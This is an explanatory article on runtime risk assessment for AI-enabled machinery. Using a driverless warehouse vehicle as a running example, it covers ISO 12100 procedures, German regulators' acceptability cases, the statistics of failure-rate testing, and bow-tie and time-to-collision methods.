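# Runtime risk assessment for AI-enabled systems

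## Risk assessment at design time and during operation

Runtime risk assessment is the practice of working out how dangerous a machine is while it is in use. Software identifies, estimates or evaluates the risk, either alone or with a person who confirms the result. The practice is part of safety engineering for physical systems such as industrial robots, driverless vehicles and medical devices. Makers of such systems normally assess risk at design time, which here means the whole period before the system goes into use, including testing and approval. Machine learning makes this harder because nobody can list in advance all the inputs on which a learned model will go wrong. Engineers have therefore proposed repeating parts of the assessment at runtime.

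### A warehouse vehicle and the basic terms

One example of an AI-enabled system is a driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. Its AI component is a model that has learned from example images to detect people in a camera feed, and the vehicle slows down when the model detects someone ahead. The vehicle also has a conventional laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a fixed zone in front of the vehicle. The scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, but it doesn't need to, because the vehicle stops if anything in that zone reflects the light.

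In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), from two German occupational safety bodies, analyse similar machines: driverless transport vehicles that move around a marked but unfenced area and use machine learning to improve their navigation. They accept a version in which conventional sensors and conventionally programmed speed control prevent collisions. If machine learning also sets the speed and continues to learn in use, they reject the design because no proven method exists for assessing the risk, even though the change need not create new hazards. By that reasoning, the warehouse vehicle is acceptable only if the scanner keeps the risk low enough on its own, whatever the camera model outputs.

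ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization, defines the basic terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving vehicle. Risk is the combination of the harm's probability and severity, so the same vehicle in a sealed aisle is still a hazard but poses almost no risk. Looser usage is common. For example, HSE's *Risk assessment*, a guidance page from the British workplace regulator, defines risk as likelihood alone. Residual risk is what remains after protective measures, and ISO distinguishes the residual risk left by the designer from the smaller one that remains once the user has taken measures too. If the scanner's beam runs at shin height, the risk of hitting someone who leans into the vehicle's path from a ladder remains after the designer's measures, and the warehouse can reduce it by keeping ladders out of the aisles.

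A barrier is a safeguard that can keep a dangerous event from causing harm. The scanner is a barrier because it still stops the vehicle when the camera model misses a person and the vehicle does not slow down. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Mattiuzzo and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers have long relied on such arguments, which offer strong circumstantial evidence rather than absolute proof.

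### The ISO 12100 loop

The conventional risk assessment procedure for machinery comes from the standard ISO 12100. According to the introduction of BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the British edition, the standard is meant to guide designers' decisions during development. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, identify it as the only "type A" machinery standard, meaning a general standard that covers all sorts of machines and on which more specific standards build. A revision is progressing slowly. According to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by the software vendor IBF Solutions, the second draft failed its vote in late 2025, a third went out for comment in August 2026, and the 2010 edition is still in place.

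The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) reprints ISO's practical guide to risk assessment, which begins with the limits of the machine. The designer records what the machine does, where it is used and by whom, along with any foreseeable misuse. For the warehouse vehicle, this includes loads, speeds, floors, lighting, the people in the aisles and workers hitching rides on it. These details define the operating limits, the conditions for which the designer built the system and obtained approval. Engineers of driverless cars call these limits an operational design domain.

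The next step is to list the hazards and the ways each could hurt someone. According to the guide, this is the most important step in any risk assessment, because a team won't take measures against a hazard it hasn't listed. A team can work backwards from a checklist of injuries (crushing, cutting, hearing loss) to their possible causes, or forwards from everything that might fail. Inexperienced teams may be tempted to consider only what is on the checklist. Working forwards finds more hazards but can take prohibitively long.

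The team then estimates the risk of each item. Severity is one half of the estimate. The other half, probability, has three elements: how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a dangerous event is, and whether a person could still avoid or limit the harm. One of the guide's example tools gives each element a score and adds up the three:

class = frequency of exposure + probability of the event + difficulty of avoidance

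For a collision with the warehouse vehicle, a team might score exposure 5, because somebody crosses its path at least once an hour. It might score the likelihood of the event 3, for "possible", and avoidance 3, because a person can usually step aside if the vehicle is slow and there is room. These scores add up to a class of 11, which a matrix combines with a severity score from 1 to 4 to give a low, medium or high risk. Teams following the guide take the worst credible assumption for every element, so exposure stays at 5 even when the aisle is empty at three in the morning.

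These numbers are less precise than they look. The guide acknowledges that data on probabilities are rare, that the scores are subjective, and that different teams will not always reach the same result. It attributes the benefit to the discipline of the process rather than the precision of the outcome. A team discussing risks can work with that imprecision, but it is a bigger problem for software that has to compare a number with a threshold many times a second.

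In evaluation, the designer decides whether the risk needs further reduction. If it does, the designer works through the measures in a fixed order of preference. Changing the design comes first, for instance by lowering the vehicle's top speed, which reduces the energy of a collision and so its severity. Safeguards such as the scanner come second. They make the dangerous event less likely but do little to reduce its severity, since a person the vehicle still hits is hurt just as badly. Instructions, warnings and training come last, and their effect depends on how well people follow them.

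Each measure can shift the machine's limits, create a new hazard or make an existing one worse, so the team repeats all the stages after adding one. For example, a vehicle that brakes hard in response to the scanner may shed its load, a hazard the team then adds to the list. The designer stops when they judge the remaining risk tolerable, also taking into account law, technical limits and cost.

A safety function, such as the scanner's stop, is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The risk assessment determines how reliably it must work. Standards express this required reliability as a Performance Level (PL, from a to e) or a Safety Integrity Level (SIL, from 1 to 4). At a higher level, the function may fail less often.

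### What the designer, the integrator and the operator know

The designer is the organisation that develops the system and is responsible for its design. It knows how the vehicle works, which images the camera model was trained on and how the model performed in tests. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the EU's machinery law, makes the manufacturer solely responsible for the conformity assessment because the manufacturer has detailed knowledge of design and production. The designer does not know the building where the vehicle will be used, so it has to make assumptions about the lighting, the traffic and the habits of the people there.

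An integrator combines machines, often from several makers, into one installation. In the warehouse, it connects the vehicles to conveyors, automatic doors and the software that dispatches them. Unlike any single maker, the integrator knows where the machines connect and what they pass to each other, but it seldom knows how any of them works internally.

The operator is the organisation that uses the system, here the warehouse company. It knows that the night shift switches off half the lights and that everybody takes a shortcut through aisle seven. ISO's guide warns designers that the quickest way to do a task may not be the way in the manual, and recommends that makers and users talk to one another wherever possible. In its discussion of noise, the probability of hearing loss depends on how loud the machine is, which the maker can measure, and on how long each worker stands beside it, which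 only the user knows.

An organisation can change roles. Under ISO's draft, a machine's designer can also be its integrator, or a user who modifies it in a way that affects safety.

### Three time scales of reassessment

During operation, the vehicle's risk can change at very different speeds, so proposals differ in how quickly they reassess it.

Software can assess the present situation within milliseconds to seconds. It repeats the estimation and evaluation steps of the loop, using current values instead of the worst credible ones. Instead of the average "somebody crosses at least once an hour", it uses measurements of whether anyone is in the aisle now, how far away they are and how fast the vehicle is going. The list of hazards stays as the designer wrote it, so the software can detect when a known danger is close but cannot identify one that nobody thought of.

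A slower check is due at each reconfiguration, when machines join or separate, for example when the vehicle docks at a conveyor or couples to another maker's trailer. The combination is in effect a new machine with new limits, so the check repeats the first step of the loop, setting the limits, and then evaluates whether the protective measures of the parts suffice for the whole. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, stress that combining safe systems does not automatically produce a safe combination. In their farming example, a baler takes control of the speed and steering of a tractor from a different manufacturer. The baler's maker analyses the hazards of the joint operation beforehand, without knowing which tractor will be used. The runtime check then only has to compare what the baler requires with what this particular tractor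 can guarantee, and perhaps cap the speed accordingly.

Over weeks or months, the designer or the operator checks whether the original estimate is still true by repeating the estimation step with field data, the records from systems in use. An unexpected incident can also reopen the identification of hazards. It is useful to track how often the last safeguard has to act. Mattiuzzo and colleagues discuss a robot that learns better ways to load pallets. They require the risk assessment to include the rate at which its loading strategy will trigger the safety functions behind it, and the strategy must not exceed that rate. The same test suits the warehouse vehicle. If the designer expected the scanner to step in for a missed person once a month and, according to the logs, it does so every day, the estimate was wrong, even though nobody has been hurt. Conventional practice includes a milder version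 of this check, as ISO's guide says it "can be useful" to review the assessment after experience with the machine.

The software's fast checks of the current situation depend on a slower check of their assumptions, such as how often the camera model misses a person at ten metres. If the assumed miss rate is too low, every calculation that uses it will underestimate the risk until someone compares the rate with the records.

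### The monitor, analyse, plan, execute cycle

The methods share a control cycle from research on self-adapting software. Schneider and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE base their version of runtime assessment on it. Monitoring collects information about the surroundings and the state of the machine. Analysis determines how risky the situation is and what the machine can currently do. Planning selects a behaviour that is safe under those conditions and reduces performance as little as possible, and execution carries it out. All four steps draw on models that engineers prepared at design time, so the cycle moves some of the assessment to runtime, but much of the work still takes place at design time.

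Suppose the warehouse vehicle approaches a junction at 1.5 metres per second while dust is clouding its camera. The monitors (software that observes the system or its surroundings and reports a measurement or an alarm) register the junction, the speed and the poor image. In the analysis step, the system infers that a person could step out from behind the shelving and that the detector would probably react late. It plans to cross at walking pace or slower, and the drive system executes the plan. A few seconds later, in a clear aisle and with a clean image, the same cycle lets the vehicle speed up again. The months-long reassessment follows the same steps, but people do most of them. The operator collects the logs, the designer's engineers analyse them and plan a change, and the change takes effect through a software update or a new rule for the warehouse.

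Schneider and colleagues state that their main goal is better performance. A machine that can assess its situation may go faster where that is safe, instead of moving slowly everywhere because it has to assume the worst. They do not rely on the cycle alone for safety. The more sophisticated, partly learned layers should work well enough that the simple, conventionally engineered "last layer of defense" rarely has to act, but that layer, which is the scanner on the warehouse vehicle, remains in place and bears the safety responsibility.

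## Why design-time assessment misses some risks of AI-based systems

Under ISO 12100, the designer lists the hazards and then estimates the risk of each one. With a learned model, either step can go wrong. The designer may miss a hazard. For example, a driverless warehouse vehicle might brake hard for each life-size cardboard figure put up for a safety campaign, and a forklift truck might run into the back of it. If nobody at the vehicle's maker thought of that, it isn't on the list. The designer may also list a hazard but be unable to estimate its risk reliably. Every designer of such a vehicle knows that the camera model will sometimes miss a person, but it is much harder to know how often. More testing can narrow down that estimate, but a missed hazard stays off the list until somebody notices it.

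### Untested inputs, missing specifications and unexplained decisions

Training data cover only a small part of the inputs a model can receive in use. Even at 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all are visual noise, but those that could show a person in a warehouse are still too many to collect. If the training images show people standing, walking and carrying boxes, the model may fail to detect a fitter lying on the floor to reach under a conveyor. Mattiuzzo and colleagues write that, because of such gaps, designers cannot reliably rule out wrong decisions during the machine's life.

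Conventional software, like AI, has too many possible inputs to test them all, but testers can choose which ones to try. If a program must brake for anything closer than two metres, they test values just below and just above that boundary and trust the program at other distances, because it follows one rule on each side. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), from the research institute of the German accident insurers, explains that this kind of test is difficult for AI because the space of possible states is so large and complex. Nobody knows where a camera model's boundaries lie. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, adds that tiny changes in the conditions can sometimes have a large effect on the output. A correct result on one image is therefore weak evidence that the model will be correct on an almost identical one.

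There is also no complete specification to test against. The laser scanner's requirement fits in one sentence (stop if anything in the zone reflects the light), and a technician can check it with a test object. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for what a person looks like, and Schneider and colleagues point out that this is why engineers train a network for the job. KAN, the commission through which German employers, employees, government and accident insurers take part in standards work, wants driverless farm machinery to detect people reliably, including children and people with impaired abilities. This goal doesn't describe every way a child can appear to a camera at the edge of a maize field.

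The surroundings are just as hard to specify. DGUV Test, the accident insurers' product testing body, gives the example of a self-driving vehicle on public roads in its *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). A full specification would need a detailed and constantly updated description of all roads and what surrounds them. Designers can and should search for rare situations in advance, but DGUV Test accepts that even a far-reaching analysis can miss some. A tester working from the specification won't find the risks from those situations either.

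Failures are harder to diagnose when a system's decisions can't be explained. When the scanner fails to stop the vehicle, a technician can usually trace the fault to a broken part or a programming mistake. According to Mattiuzzo and colleagues, designers of neural networks have often been unable to explain their system's behaviour satisfactorily, even after the event. If the camera model misses a kneeling worker, the engineers may not find out whether the cause was the pose, the shadow of the shelving or the colour of the jacket. They then don't know which other situations would trigger the same fault, or whether retraining has removed it.

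This also undermines an assumption in conventional safety engineering, which treats hardware faults as random, because parts wear out, and software faults as systematic, meaning that they come from a mistake somebody can find and correct. Mattiuzzo and colleagues consider that division untenable for most machine-learning methods. Simpler models that people can interpret are a partial solution, and *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* recommends them, though it concedes that they are often less accurate. Even a decision tree, whose every step can be inspected, can grow too complex for traditional methods to evaluate its results in advance.

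### Changes after approval

A model that keeps learning in use soon differs from the one its designer tested. DGUV Test explains that continuous learning can correct gaps in the original training data and adapt a system to gradually changing conditions. But someone must then also verify the system continuously, which is very difficult. For example, a warehouse vehicle that sets its own speed from experience might drive faster and faster down an aisle after months of quiet nights. It might still be driving that fast on the evening when the annual stocktaking brings twenty people into the aisle. The program would contain no error in the usual sense, but the vehicle would have learned a strategy that worked on its data and doesn't match what its designers wanted.

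Freezing the model prevents this, but the warehouse still changes. The operator installs new lamps, polishes the floor or hires seasonal staff who don't know how the vehicles behave. The camera images may then differ from the training data, and monitors can only partly detect this distribution shift.

People's behaviour varies from one second to the next, which is a particular problem for design-time assessment when they work beside robot arms. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025) argue that existing assessment procedures are often insufficient for such workplaces. Their method tracks the distance between the robot and parts of the worker's body, the robot's speed and the direction of the worker's head. A worker who is looking away is less likely to dodge the arm, but a design-time assessment has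 to use one value for avoidance whichever way the worker is facing.

BAuA, Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, considers the usual methods of risk analysis no longer adequate for networked production systems with self-learning software. One such method is the fault tree, which diagrams how failures of single parts combine into an accident. In *From Classical to Advanced Risk Methods*, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues (2025) applied it to a tabletop model of a circuit-board production line that users can rearrange. Fault trees dealt well with spare machines that take over when another fails, but could not represent processes running in parallel or failures that arise in the process itself. For example, every soldering step in the model line heats the board, so a failure during soldering can leave it hot enough to burn someone. Representing that hazard required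 a more elaborate risk model that follows the temperature from step to step.

Finally, attackers look for weaknesses the designer overlooked. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) observes that a security assessment made during design depends on the information available then, so it cannot account for a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a flaw the defenders don't know about. The assessment may also ignore what the system is doing when it is attacked. For example, interference with satellite navigation is more dangerous when a car is on a motorway than when it is parked.

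Hamad and Steinhorst also discuss the WannaCry ransomware, which exploited a flaw that already had a patch, but many users had not installed it. The risk was known, and its size depended on how many machines were still unpatched. An operator can look up that number, but a designer cannot work it out before sale.

### How much testing a low failure rate takes

For risks that are known but lack a number, the obvious remedy is to test for longer. A short calculation shows how far that goes. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random with a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

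e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. One vehicle that runs day and night for 100 days without a dangerous failure supports a claim of less than one dangerous failure per 800 hours. A safety function at Performance Level d, the second highest of five levels, must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous operation by one machine.

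A fleet of 340 vehicles can collect the required hours in a year, but a single dangerous failure in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The result also applies only to the model and conditions tested. If the designer retrains the model, or sells the vehicle to cold stores with fog in the aisles, then strictly speaking the count starts again.

Ordinary software has the same problem, as Butler and Finelli concluded at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that neither statistical models of how software improves as engineers remove its faults nor running several separately written programs side by side, which assumes that the versions fail independently, solved the problem. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the reliability levels anyone can claim with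 scientific justification are "relatively modest". But engineers can also gain confidence in ordinary software by reading the code and comparing it with a specification. They largely cannot do this with a neural network, so they have to rely more on statistics.

The same bound applies to encounters as well as hours. If the camera model detects the person in 3,000 varied test encounters without a miss, the designer can claim a miss rate below one in a thousand. That may be a good rate for a vision system, but a vehicle that meets one person an hour could then miss somebody every thousand hours. If every miss caused an accident, the accident rate would be a thousand times the limit for Performance Level d. Fraunhofer's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the German research organisation, rejects relaxing the limit for AI, saying that a safety level "five-to-eight orders of magnitude worse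 than today" is not an option. It also rejects a ban on machine learning in safety-critical systems, and proposes safety engineering around the model instead.

### The KAN and BAuA cases

In 2021, Mattiuzzo and colleagues at KAN and BAuA classified machines by how their control strategies can affect safety. They define a strategy as the rules, programmed or learned, that a control system uses to make decisions. The table lists their four cases and their assessment of each under the EU's Machinery Directive.

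| Case | Condition | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine's design prevents the strategy's decisions from affecting safety, directly or indirectly | No implications for safety | A crop sprayer recognises weeds with a learned model, and a filtered cab protects the driver |
| 1 | Decisions that affect safety depend only on strategies that proven methods can assess | Acceptable without limitation | In a die-casting plant, a fixed decision tree detects sensor faults and triggers a safe stop |
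| 2a | Proven methods cannot assess every strategy involved, but the machine's design prevents unacceptable or new risks | Acceptable under certain conditions | A driverless vehicle learns to navigate, while conventional sensors and speed control prevent collisions |
| 2b | Proven methods cannot assess every strategy involved, and the machine's design cannot rule out unacceptable or new risks | Not acceptable | A driverless vehicle also learns its speed control, and goes on learning in use |

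The examples for case 0 come from ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021), a technical report on machine learning that accompanies ISO 12100. Besides the sprayer and a robot that learns to load pallets, it describes a laser cutter that uses 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins to lift finished parts out of a metal sheet. If a part sticks, the machine tries other learned ways of freeing it, behind guards that keep people out. Somebody has to open the guard to clear parts that remain stuck. Mattiuzzo and colleagues therefore require, as they do for the pallet robot, that the learned strategy not result in people going in more often than assumed in the risk assessment.

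ISO's report also gives an example with safety implications, driverless vehicles in an area without fences. Mattiuzzo and colleagues adapted this example for their two versions of the vehicle. But the report excludes the hard cases, which are sensors and other safety-related controls that use AI, and machines whose learned functions may act beyond specified limits.

The label applies to the whole machine, so the same camera model can appear under different labels. If the warehouse vehicle uses the model only to count people for a traffic report, it falls under case 0. If the model slows the vehicle down early and the scanner can always stop it in time, it is case 2a. If the vehicle relies on the model to travel too fast for the scanner to stop it in time, it is case 2b. The hazard in case 2b is familiar, but the estimate of how often the vehicle would hit someone fails.

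Mattiuzzo and colleagues list what would make 2b acceptable. Designers would need a recognised method for developing the learned speed control and a way to check its reliability. The function would have to reach the required Performance Level or Safety Integrity Level with the AI component included. After each learning step, a check would also have to confirm that the machine still stays within the limits in its risk assessment. If the vehicle learns while in use, this check is a form of runtime assessment.

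KAN's *Standardization of AI* (2025) states that established methods cannot yet describe and evaluate all AI processes, and that how far they help must be decided case by case. Where AI performs a safety function, manufacturers must demonstrate that its wrong decisions cannot lead to unsafe behaviour. If the overall risk in operation becomes too high, the system must switch to a safe state. This requires estimating the risk while the system runs, but KAN doesn't say how to do so.

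BAuA's researchers have moved towards safety cases. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) propose that designers write down the assumptions behind the safety argument and collect field data to test them. A maker could start with a few machines under human supervision, as robotaxi companies have done, and reduce the supervision as the argument gets stronger. The safety argument would then develop during use, instead of being settled by a yes-or-no verdict before sale. Wolny and colleagues acknowledge that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, and they knew of no detailed safety case for AI in machinery.

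### Freezing, narrowing and guarding the model

Not everybody accepts that machines need to assess their own risk. An engineer can instead freeze the model before sale, restrict the vehicle to a well-lit area with trained staff, and add a conventional safeguard. Similarly, under DGUV Test's principles, designers should use conventional technology wherever it can do the job, and AI may assist people but does not count as a safety function. A conventional "decision-maker" can then keep the machine's risk acceptable whatever the model outputs. DGUV Test said in 2021 that its preference for conventional technology reflected the state of the art and might have to be dropped as the technology advances. Four years later, Beckers still regarded a rigorous safety proof for AI as impossible with classical methods, and recommended assistance functions to benefit from AI in the meantime. The conventional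 safeguards must be sufficient without these functions.

If the scanner alone reduces the risk to an acceptable level, developers don't have to prove that the camera model's failure rate is anywhere near one per million hours. A few thousand test encounters are enough to show that the model is useful. Freezing the model removes the risk from continued learning, and narrow operating limits reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs. This is probably the right design for a slow vehicle in a tidy warehouse, where a sophisticated risk calculation would add cost and new faults for little benefit.

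Some assessment is still needed even then. DGUV Test requires manufacturers to collect and review information from the field, because an advance analysis can miss rare situations and the surroundings can change. The safeguard's assumptions may also fail. For example, dust that obscures the camera may also impair the scanner, and ladders may appear in aisles that previously had none. But people can do these checks every few months.

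The more serious objection is that worst-case assumptions limit what the machine can do. Suppose the vehicle needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It stops within about 1.6 metres at 1.5 metres per second, but needs 5.4 metres at twice that speed. Since the scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, a protective zone of that length would make the vehicle stop for the shelving at every turn. A designer working from worst-case assumptions will therefore keep the vehicle slow even in long empty aisles at night.

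Schneider and colleagues describe the same problem for automated cars. One established approach gives the cars fixed rules, such as how much distance to keep to the side. Human drivers break these rules quite often in ordinary traffic, so a car that follows them strictly may drive too cautiously without necessarily being safer.

Simple safeguards don't work for some functions. A circular saw must let wood reach the blade but keep hands away from it. A sensor that stops the saw for any object would also stop it for the wood, so the safeguard has to recognise a hand. Driverless farm machinery similarly has to distinguish people from the crop they are standing in. Wolny and colleagues expect AI-based safety functions to permit forms of production that traditional safeguards rule out. In such machines the learned model is part of the safeguard, and it isn't always possible to put another safeguard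 around it.

### Finding missed risks and regaining performance

Runtime risk assessment thus has two purposes. One is to find risks that the designer missed or underestimated. The other, which Schneider and colleagues call their main goal, is to recover the performance lost to worst-case assumptions. The two often appear together in the literature, but they require different kinds of evidence.

An assessment that looks for missed risks can only make the machine more cautious. If a monitor overlooks dust on a vehicle's camera, the vehicle is about as dangerous as it would be without the monitor, as long as nobody has relaxed another safeguard because of it. False alarms waste time, and too many of them may tempt staff to switch the monitor off. People still have to find the risks missing from the designer's list, mostly in incident reports and other field data.

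An assessment used to improve performance lets the machine do more, for instance travel at 3 metres per second because the aisle appears to be empty. A mistaken assessment can then cause an injury that the slower design would have avoided. The consequences depend on the safeguard. If the scanner's zone lengthens to 5.4 metres before the vehicle speeds up, and the camera model misses a person, the only result is an abrupt stop. If the zone stays at 1.6 metres, the vehicle cannot stop in time. The runtime estimate is then a safety function and needs the same proof of reliability that was unavailable for the camera model.

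## Calculating the risk of the current situation

Software can estimate the current risk in two main ways. It can take the designer's analysis of how an accident could happen and fill in probabilities for the current conditions, or it can predict where people and machines will be over the next few seconds and rate how dangerous that is.

### From a bow-tie diagram to a collision rate

In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) at Vanderbilt University take the first route. They start from a bow-tie diagram, which engineers normally draw at design time to show how a hazard could lead to harm. The knot of the bow tie is the "top event", the moment when the hazard gets out of control. Threats that can cause it are on the left, possible consequences are on the right, and barriers lie along the lines connecting them to the knot. Barriers on the left can prevent the top event, and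 those on the right can stop it from causing harm.

For the warehouse vehicle, the threat is a person entering its path. The camera model is the barrier on the left, because it normally slows the vehicle in time. If it misses the person, the vehicle approaches them too fast, which is the top event. The scanner is the barrier on the right, and if it also fails, the vehicle hits the person.

An ordinary bow-tie diagram stays as the engineers drew it. Hartsell and colleagues attach a frequency to each threat and a failure probability to each barrier, and let both depend on the current state s. The state consists of the faults present in the system, conditions such as rain, and the readings of the monitors. The rate of harm is then a product:

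rate of collisions = rate of encounters × P(camera model fails, given s) × P(scanner fails, given s)

If several threats can lead to the same top event, the software adds their contributions. It then uses the formula 1 − e^(−λt) to convert the resulting rate λ into the chance of at least one collision within time t.

Suppose someone enters the vehicle's path twice an hour. With invented failure probabilities, the calculation gives these results:

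| Current state | Camera model fails | Scanner fails | Collisions per hour | Chance of a collision in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00002 | 0.016% |
| Glare | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.16% |
| Glare and a dirty scanner | 10% | 1% | 0.002 | 1.6% |

In normal conditions, the vehicle would hit someone about once in 50,000 hours. Glare and a dirty scanner each make a collision ten times as likely. Together they make it a hundred times as likely, or once in 500 hours. A worker who sees two separate warning lights may not realise that the combined risk is so high.

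Hartsell and colleagues update the probability of each event but keep its severity class fixed, leaving severity updates to future work. A collision at 1.5 metres per second therefore has the same severity class as one at 0.3 metres per second, although the vehicle has 25 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed.

### How simulation supplies the failure probabilities

Engineers can seldom look up how often a learned model fails in glare, so Hartsell and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They set up scenes in which only one threat can occur and vary everything else. Each time the threat appears, the barrier either holds or lets the top event happen. If it fails k times in n encounters under a given condition, they estimate its failure probability as

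(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. For the warehouse vehicle, 100 misses in 1,000 simulated encounters with glare would give 101/1,002, or about 10%. The added 1 and 2 barely change that estimate, but they keep the software from treating a barrier as perfect because it hasn't failed yet. After 300 encounters without a failure, the estimate is still 0.33%. The scanner would need 998 encounters without a failure to reach the 0.1% in the table. Claiming the same rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000, because Laplace's rule gives a best guess and not an upper bound.

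The number of possible conditions is a bigger difficulty. In Hartsell and colleagues' test car, the success of the learned controller depended on seven readings: a blur detector and a blockage detector on each of three cameras, and a monitor of how unusual the images were. The six detectors alone have 64 combinations of on and off. Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenarios for this barrier, estimated the effect of each reading separately, and combined the results assuming the readings were independent. This requires far fewer simulations, but it can miss conditions that are worse together. For example, a camera model might work in low sun and in light dust but detect nothing when the sun lights up the dust.

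### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently. Hartsell and colleagues assume that no two barriers share a cause of failure, but in the warehouse, dust could easily cause more than one barrier to fail.

Suppose 1% of encounters happen in thick dust, where the camera model misses half of the people and the scanner misses 5%. In clean air both do a little better than their averages, so the overall failure rates are still 1% and 0.1%. Multiplying those averages gives 0.00002 collisions an hour, as before. But in dust, both barriers fail in 2.5% of encounters. Those failures alone produce 0.0005 collisions an hour, 25 times the calculated rate.

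The obvious fix is to include dust in the state. If a monitor reports dust, the software uses the failure probabilities for dusty conditions and calculates 0.05 collisions an hour, or one every 20 hours of dusty operation. In clean air, it calculates 0.000005 an hour. The barriers can then be independent within each state, even though they aren't independent overall.

This works only if the software knows which state it is in. When the state is uncertain, ReSonAte's formulas average over the possible states, but separately for the barriers on each side of the knot. For the warehouse vehicle, the camera model would get its average of 1% and the scanner its average of 0.1%, and the product would again be 0.00002. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) represents shared causes explicitly in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends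 on the variables that influence it. Dust would be a single variable with arrows to both the camera model and the scanner.

### The ReSonAte driving experiment

Hartsell and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car in CARLA, an open driving simulator. A neural network steered the car through a town, and a radar-based emergency brake was the second barrier. The team varied the clouds and rain, blurred or partly covered the cameras, and made some images too bright. They then compared the estimated collision rate with the number of collisions in 608 simulated drives.

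The comparison used log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a forecast gave to what happened. Values closer to zero are better. The changing estimate scored −709.8, while the best fixed rate, 0.829 collisions a minute, scored −740.7. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, although it is the logarithm of one. Spread over 608 drives, the difference means that the changing estimate gave a typical outcome about 5% more probability than the fixed rate did, which is a real but modest improvement for any single drive. The fixed rate also had an advantage in this comparison, because the team calculated it afterwards from the same collisions.

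Estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high. This error is on the cautious side, but it would slow a real vehicle unnecessarily.

The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. In the extra time, a warehouse vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 30 centimetres, so designers have to include the monitors' delay in the stopping distance.

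This was early work on a prototype that crashed about 50 times an hour. The warehouse vehicle's rate in normal conditions is about 2.5 million times lower, and the experiment cannot show whether the estimates are accurate at so low a rate. If the scanner failed in 0.2% of encounters rather than the assumed 0.1%, the true collision rate would be double the estimate, and nobody would notice for years. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that accidents in mature products often come from rare combinations of faults and conditions, which random simulation seldom produces.

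The same group's follow-up, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), stores the learned probabilities in tables that the software looks up during use. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) also builds on barriers but uses coarse probability classes instead of rates. In its example, five barriers move an event from the most frequent of five classes to the second rarest. The residual risk starts at this approved baseline and can change over the system's life. Such work is still uncommon. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), an essay on software that adjusts itself during operation, concludes that research on how these systems make decisions has "largely ignored" estimated risk.

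### Building the risk model from the robot's behaviour

To draw a bow-tie diagram, engineers need to know what the machine will do, but a robot arm that has learned its own way of working may take steps nobody planned. *Concept* (Grimmeisen, Sautter and Morozov, 2024) therefore proposes generating the risk model from the robot's observed behaviour.

The input is a simulation of the robot running its learned control program. A logger records the position and speed of each joint, and a neural network divides the recording into skills such as moving, picking up and carrying. Software then lists which parts are active during each skill and how hard they work. It combines this list with failure probabilities supplied by experts to build a fault tree for each skill. If the failure of any one active part is enough to make the skill fail, the tree roughly adds up the parts' failure probabilities.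 If a part has a backup, both must fail, so the tree multiplies their probabilities. Finally, a Markov chain, a model that moves from one state to the next with fixed probabilities, links the skills in the order the robot used them.

In their example, an arm moves to a test tube, picks it up, carries it and puts it down. If the fault trees gave failure probabilities of 1, 3, 2 and 3 in 10,000 for these four skills, the whole task would fail about 9 times in 10,000. If retraining led the arm to put the tube down and pick it up again on the way, the software would add those steps to the chain and the figure would rise to 15.

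The proposal is a concept without test results, and it mainly covers hardware failures. For example, it would estimate how often the gripper breaks while holding a tube of acid, but not how often the learned program moves the tube too close to someone's face.

### Time-to-collision and safe distances

The second route needs no diagram of causes. According to Schneider and colleagues, a predictive method must choose which features of the situation to observe, project them into the future and rate the result. The simplest version observes distance and speed:

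time-to-collision = gap / closing speed

If the warehouse vehicle is 6 metres from a person and approaches at 1.5 metres per second, the time-to-collision is 4 seconds. If the person walks towards the vehicle at the same speed, the time falls to 2 seconds. The calculation is fast and easy to check, but it assumes that the vehicle and the person will keep their current speed and direction. It therefore shows no risk to someone standing beside the aisle with their back to the vehicle, even if they are about to step backwards into its path.

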